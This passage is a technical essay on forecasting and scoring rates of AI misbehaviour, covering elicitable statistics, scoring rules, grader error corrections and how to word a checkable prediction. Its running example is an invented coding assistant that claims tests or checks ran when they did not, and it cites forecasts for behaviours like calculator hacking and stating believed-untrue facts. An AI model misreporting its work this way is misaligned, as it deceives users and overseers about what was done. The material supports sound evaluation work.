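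A prediction about the worst category must state the minimum share of real use a category needs. Without a minimum, a single prompt could count as a category, and the worst category would just be the worst prompt. A category with at least a fraction α of use cannot have an average failure rate above T(α), the tail average from the previous section. For the invented assistant, this limit is 20% for categories with at least 0.02% of use, and the trap prompts reach it exactly. For categories with at least 0.1% of use, the limit is about 4%.

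In a separate project on simulated deployments, Anthropic publishes case studies of harmful behaviour with rough estimates of its frequency. Each estimate applies to an invented scenario, so a forecaster has to weight it by the share of real use that resembles that scenario.

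## How should the prediction be worded and scored?

After choosing a statistic to summarise how p(x) varies between prompts, the forecaster is still unsure what value it will take. They therefore also have to choose which point in their probability distribution for that value to report.

Suppose a forecaster is predicting a model's usage-weighted average. They give a 90% chance to a rate of 1 in a million and a 10% chance to a rate of 1 in 1,000. The median of this belief is 1 in a million, but the mean is

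0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000101,

or about 1 in 10,000. Over a million responses the forecaster should expect about 101 failures, because there is a 10% chance of roughly 1,000 and a 90% chance of roughly one. A company that planned its support staff around the median would plan for one.

The choice of statistic and the choice of point are independent. Suppose the developer of the invented coding assistant has tried to stop it making up checks on trap prompts. A forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance the fix worked completely and a 20% chance it did nothing. The forecaster could report any of these four numbers.

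| Statistic over prompts | Median of the forecaster's belief | Mean of the forecaster's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Usage-weighted average | 1.1 in a million | 9.1 in a million |
| 99.99th percentile, Q(10,000) | 1 in 10,000 | 4% |

Variation across prompts is easy to confuse with the forecaster's uncertainty because the same terms describe both. "The median rate" can mean the rate on a typical prompt or the middle of the forecaster's beliefs about the rate, and "95%" can mean a percentile of prompts or a degree of confidence.

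### Why the target has to come before the score

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulates three forecasters who predict a volatile asset's value on each of 100,000 days without being told which summary statistic to report. One knows the process that generates the values and reports each day's true mean. The other two ignore the data and each report a fixed number. The table gives each forecaster's average error under four common measures, where x is the forecast, y is the outcome and lower is better.

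| Forecaster | Squared error, (x − y)² | Absolute error, \|x − y\| | Percentage error, \|x − y\|/y | Relative error, \|x − y\|/x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the true mean | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Always reports 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Always reports 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The forecaster who understands the process wins only on squared error, but could have won on all four measures if they had known in advance which one applied. For absolute error they should have reported the median, which is 0.455 times the mean here, and for relative error a number 2.37 times the mean. Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a forecast must either announce the scoring function beforehand or name the target, such as the mean or a quantile, and use a score that suits it.

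A score suits a target if honest reporting of the target gives the best expected result. Let F be the forecaster's probability distribution for the outcome Y, and let T(F) be the target. The target is elicitable if there is a scoring function S for which

E[S(x, Y)] is smallest at x = T(F), and only there,

for every distribution F under consideration. The mean is elicitable because

E[(x − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (x − E[Y])²,

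and only the second term depends on the report. Quantiles are elicitable through the pinball loss, which charges different prices for forecasts that are too high and too low:

S(x, y) = (1 − α)(x − y) if x ≥ y, and α(y − x) if x < y.

If F is continuous, the expected loss changes with x at the rate F(x) − α, so it is lowest where F(x) = α. With α = 0.95, the loss for a forecast that is too low is 19 times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount, so forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting their 95th percentile. With α = 0.5, the two losses are equal, so forecasters scored by absolute error do best to report their median.

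### Log scores and ratio errors

Rates of misbehaviour come from counts, and a natural score uses the probability that the forecast gave to the count. If K of N responses show the behaviour and the forecast rate is p, the binomial log score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)].

Williams and colleagues used this score, divided by N, for the hypotheses in OpenAI's preregistration. The expected score depends on the forecaster's belief only through the expected number of failures, so the best report is the mean of the belief. In the rest of their analysis, they judged each forecast p by how many times too high or too low it was, max(p/A, A/p), where A is the real rate. They care more about large ratio errors than about absolute ones, but found the ratio poorly suited to statistical testing.

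The forecaster who gives 90% to 1 in a million and 10% to 1 in 1,000 should report very different numbers under these scores.

| Score | Best report |
|---|---|
| Squared error or binomial log score | 1 in 9,900 |
| Average of max(p/A, A/p) | 1 in 95,000 |
| Absolute error, or average of \|log(p/A)\| | 1 in a million |
| Pinball loss with α = 0.95 | 1 in 1,000 |

Averaging the ratio itself rewards a compromise between the two possible rates, while averaging its logarithm rewards the median. Percentage error is worse than any of these. If the belief is reversed, so that the forecaster is 90% sure the rate is 1 in 1,000, they should still report 1 in a million under percentage error, because a report 1,000 times too high gives an error of 999 and one 1,000 times too low gives an error of less than 1. Gneiting warns that this measure, which businesses use widely, encourages severe underforecasting.

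The log score and the ratio also rate different misses as bad. The table below shows both for five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts. The penalty is the forecast's log score minus the score the real rate would have earned, calculated from the published rates.

| Misbehaviour | Forecast per 100,000 | Real rate per 100,000 | Wrong by a factor of | Log penalty per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts it believes untrue | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 105 |
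| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 73 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 14 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 | 14 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The forecast for calculator hacking was by far the worst by ratio, but the forecast for untrue facts was worse by log score because that behaviour is nine times as common. For a small relative error ε, the penalty per response is about Aε²/2, where A is the behaviour's frequency, so the same relative error is penalised 100 times as heavily on a behaviour that is 100 times as frequent. This weighting is reasonable if every failure does similar harm, but it is a poor way to judge forecasts of extremism alongside forecasts of needless confirmation requests, since an average over categories will mostly reflect the common ones. A developer who cares about rare categories should score each category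 separately.

Zeros are a problem for both measures. The log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if even one failure occurs, and a ratio to zero is undefined. Williams and colleagues therefore turned counts into rates with the formula (K + ½)/(N + 1), so no failures in 200,000 responses becomes 1 in 400,000. With this formula, the ratio depends heavily on sample size when no failures are found. A forecast of 1 in 100,000 is too high by a factor of 2 if the evaluator finds no failures in 100,000 responses, and by a factor of 20 if they find none in a million.

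### Tail averages and maxima

The same theory applies to statistics over prompts, where the outcome is the p(x) of a randomly drawn prompt and an evaluator scores the forecast against many such draws. Squared error rewards reporting the mean over prompts, and the pinball loss rewards reporting an upper quantile. Gneiting proves that no score does the same for the tail average.

No score can guarantee that the best forecast is the true average failure rate over the worst half of prompts. For example, every prompt in one population might fail half the time, while in another a quarter of the prompts always fail and the rest never do. The average over the worst half is 50% in both. If such a score existed, 50% would be the best forecast for each population, and therefore for an equal mixture of them, because the expected score on the mixture is the average of the two expected scores. But the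 worst half of the mixture contains all the prompts that always fail and some that fail half the time, so its average is 62.5%.

Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, found a way round this. They proved that a tail average can be scored if the forecaster also reports the quantile where the tail begins, under mild conditions. They describe a whole family of scores for the pair. One member, rewritten here for high values of p(x), is

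S(q, t, y) = e^(−t) [q + max(y − q, 0)/α − t − 1],

where q is the forecast quantile, t is the forecast tail average over the worst fraction α, and y is the p(x) of the prompt drawn. For any t, the expected score is lowest when q is the true quantile. The expected value of q + max(y − q, 0)/α is then exactly the tail average, so the best t is the tail average too. A forecaster who wants to predict the invented assistant's average over its worst 0.1% of prompts, about 4%, should therefore also predict its 99.9th percentile, which is 1 in 10,000.

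Reporting other statistics alongside a maximum generally doesn't make it elicitable. Suppose the highest p(x) in a population of prompts is 0.2, and someone adds a tiny share λ of prompts with a p(x) of 0.95. The maximum jumps to 0.95 however small λ is. But if a forecast of 0.2 had a better expected score than a forecast of 0.95 before the addition, it will still have a better one afterwards if λ is small enough, because expected scores change only gradually with λ. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, use an argument of this kind to show that the maximum is not elicitable. They add that, under mild conditions, it remains so when reported with any finite number of other well-behaved statistics.

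Even asking for the entire distribution does not ensure an accurate maximum. Scores for whole distributions are called proper if the true distribution gets the best expected score. Brehmer and Strokorb show that if a forecast wrongly includes a share λ of prompts from some worse population, the expected penalty is at most λ/(1 − λ) times a constant. When λ is small, the forecast maximum could therefore be far too high with almost no penalty.

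These results concern scoring against randomly drawn prompts. A forecaster can avoid them by predicting the single number that a stated procedure will return, such as the highest p(x) that a named search finds with 10,000 queries, or the tail average computed from a stated sample. The forecaster can report the median of their belief about that number, and an evaluator can score it by absolute error. But any bias in the procedure then becomes part of the target. If luck inflates the highest measured rates, a good forecaster will predict the inflated figure. This approach also doesn't help with claims about every possible prompt, since no procedure can confirm them.

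### Nobody observes p(x)

The scores for statistics over prompts assume that the evaluator knows p(x) for each prompt drawn. In practice, the evaluator sees only yes-or-no labels on a limited number of responses, as Kher and colleagues point out.

Scoring forecasts on single responses does no harm when the target is the mean. A single response to a random prompt fails with probability A, the usage-weighted average, so squared error or the log score rewards forecasting A. Single responses can't be used to score a forecast of a quantile. The invented assistant, with its rare and dangerous traps, produces the same pattern of labels as an assistant that fails 4.1 times in 100,000 on every prompt. The 99.99th percentile of the failure probability is 0.2 for the first assistant and 0.000041 for the second, but no amount of single-response data could show which forecast was right.

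Sampling a second response to each prompt begins to distinguish the two assistants. Both responses fail 8 times in a million for the first assistant and 1.7 times in a billion for the second. With k responses per prompt, we can estimate the averages of p(x), p(x)² and so on up to p(x)^k, but nothing more about the shape of the distribution.

Suppose a forecaster predicts that 1 prompt in 5,000 has a p(x) above 1%. To check this to within about 10%, the evaluator needs about 100 such prompts, which takes a sample of 500,000. With 20 responses to each prompt, nearly 99% of traps will produce at least one failure. The evaluator can then collect 1,000 fresh responses to each of the 110 or so prompts that produced a failure. The total is about 10.1 million responses, compared with 2.4 million to measure the average equally well. This is a favourable case, because traps produce failures so often.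 A prompt with a p(x) of 1.5% also exceeds the threshold, but it has a 74% chance of producing no failures in the first 20 responses.

Kher and colleagues note that if the grader can label the same output differently on different runs, the estimated probability describes the whole evaluation pipeline, including the grader, and not the model alone.

### Grader errors can outnumber the failures

Suppose the grader catches 90% of the assistant's invented checks and wrongly flags one honest response in 10,000, which would make it excellent by most standards. In a million responses there are about 41 invented checks, and the grader flags 37 of them along with 100 honest responses. About 73% of its flags are false, and the measured rate is 13.7 per 100,000 instead of the true rate of 4.1.

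Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, deal with this problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of content every day. If r is the share of real violations that the grader catches and f is the share of clean items that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = rA + f(1 − A).

When A is small, false alarms matter far more than misses. Missing a tenth of the failures lowers the measured rate by at most a tenth, but false alarms can make it many times larger. Dobi and colleagues find that their grader's false alarms are usually borderline content, so an inflated rate still partly reflects what users see. For invented checks, a borderline case might be an assistant that says the tests "should pass".

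False alarms also hide improvement. If a new version of the assistant made up checks half as often, the measured rate would fall only from 13.7 to 11.8 per 100,000, so a correct prediction that the true rate would halve would look wrong.

Rearranging the formula gives a correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

A = (measured rate − f)/(r − f).

Here it returns 4.1 per 100,000, provided that the evaluator knows f. If f were really 1.2 in 10,000 and the evaluator still used 1 in 10,000, the corrected rate would be 6.3, more than half as high again as the truth. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a standard error that allows for this uncertainty. In the notation used here, it is the square root of

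[R(1 − R)/n + (1 − A)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + A² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²,

where R is the measured rate over n responses, and people have checked the grader on m₀ clean responses and m₁ failures. For a rare behaviour the middle term usually dominates. With a million graded responses, 10,000 checked clean ones and 100 checked failures, the standard error is about 11 per 100,000, nearly three times the rate itself. Raising the number of checked clean responses to a million would bring it down to 1.7, but few evaluators can pay people to read a million responses.

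Lee and colleagues show that a grader's error rates can be measured once and reused for every new model if the errors depend only on whether a response is truly good or bad. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the errors can also depend on which model wrote the response. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, r − f was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, where 0 would mean that the verdicts carried no information. Correcting both models' scores with one model's error rates could rank them in the wrong order with high apparent confidence. The grader was much less accurate there than in the coding assistant example, but when a behaviour is rare, even a small change in f can make the correction wrong.

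A grader that misses most failures causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five*, a 2026 study of automatic judges for agents that handle customers' transactions, describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns people found. The study warns that when such a judge flags nothing, no correction formula can recover the true failure rate, and only independent checks by people can bound it.

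For rare behaviours, it takes less work to have people check every flag. A million responses from the assistant produce only 137 flags, and reviewing them would leave the 37 real cases. To allow for misses, the evaluator then divides the count by r, estimated from a collection of known failures. Evaluators can also replace judgement with a mechanical rule where one exists. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within set limits, uses the violations that a program can verify as a lower bound, adds the judge's flags to get a main estimate, and treats the corrected rate as a test of how much the judge's errors matter. A mechanical rule suits invented checks well, since evaluators can tell from a log of the assistant's tool use whether a check ran.

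### A prediction that someone could score

Suppose a developer plans to release Assistant 2, a new version of the invented assistant, on 15 February 2027. A complete prediction might read as follows.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Assistant 2 as released, with the product's standard system prompt, tools and sampling settings. The prediction is void if the developer changes any of these before the measurement ends. |
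| Behaviour | The response states that a test, build or other check ran, and the tool log shows that it did not. |
| Grader | A named version of a language model, with published instructions, flags possible cases. Two engineers compare each flag with the log, and a third settles disagreements. Only confirmed cases count, with no correction for missed ones. |
| Prompts and weights | All prompts that customers send from 1 to 14 March 2027. Each prompt counts once, so common requests carry more weight. |
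| Statistic | The usage-weighted average, measured as the share of sampled responses with a confirmed case. |
| Number of responses | 2 million prompts drawn uniformly at random, with the one response that the customer received. |
| Forecast | 3.7 per 100,000, the mean of the forecaster's belief about the measured rate. |
| 90% interval | 1.8 to 6.5 per 100,000, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of that belief. |
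| Scoring rule | For the forecast, the binomial log score, compared with a rival forecaster's prediction of 6.0 per 100,000. For the interval, the sum of the pinball losses at its two ends, using the logarithm of the rate and adding half a case to the count. |
| Dates | Published on 1 February 2027 and scored on 31 March 2027. |

The forecaster expects no change from the old version's true rate of 4.1 per 100,000. The forecast is 3.7 because the grader catches nine cases in ten and the wording doesn't correct for the ones it misses. The engineers should expect to review about 274 flags and confirm about 74 of them. The interval has to cover sampling variation as well as uncertainty about the model, because the evaluator will score it against a measured rate.

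If the engineers confirm 80 cases, the measured rate is 4.0 per 100,000. The forecast then beats the rival by 7.3 points on the log score, because it gave a count of 80 about 1,500 times the probability that the rival did. The pinball losses at the two ends of the interval add up to 0.06. If the measured rate were 13 per 100,000, twice the upper end, they would add up to 0.76. A wider interval would reduce that loss but increase the loss whenever the rate fell inside it, so the forecaster gains nothing by overstating their uncertainty. The two losses can be added because each is lowest on average when the forecaster reports the quantile they believe. Gneiting shows that a quantile can be scored just as well on a logarithmic scale.

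### Three faulty versions

The prediction "Assistant 2 will invent a check in about 4 of every 100,000 responses" doesn't specify the prompts or the grader. If Assistant 2 behaves exactly like the original invented assistant, an evaluator could report 3.7 per 100,000 from confirmed cases in real use, 13.7 from unchecked flags, or 6,700 from a test with equal numbers of ordinary, pressured and trap prompts. The prediction also doesn't specify whether 4 is a mean or a median, or how far from 4 a result can be and still count as "about 4".

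The prediction "Fewer than 1% of prompts will make Assistant 2 invent a check" omits the number of responses per prompt. With one response each, 0.004% of customers' prompts would produce an invented check. This would rise to 0.75% with 10,000 responses each and about 2% with 100,000, so the prediction fails if the evaluator samples enough responses. A prediction with a threshold, such as "fewer than 1% of customers' prompts have a p(x) above 1 in 1,000", would not depend on the number of responses, although the evaluator would still need enough of them to measure p(x).

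A forecaster might write, "We are 95% confident that Assistant 2's 99.99th-percentile failure rate is below 10%." This separates confidence from the percentile over prompts, but doesn't specify which prompts will be tested, or how many. A sample of 1,000 customer prompts has an 82% chance of containing no traps, in which case the prediction will seem correct. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 20 traps, enough to put the measured percentile near 20% and show that the prediction was wrong. The forecaster also names no scoring rule, so they could dismiss the miss as the one in 20 they had allowed for. Under a log score, the penalty for a 95% forecast is 0.05 when it is right and 3.0 when it is wrong, so a forecaster who is wrong much more often than one time in 20 would score better by claiming less confidence.
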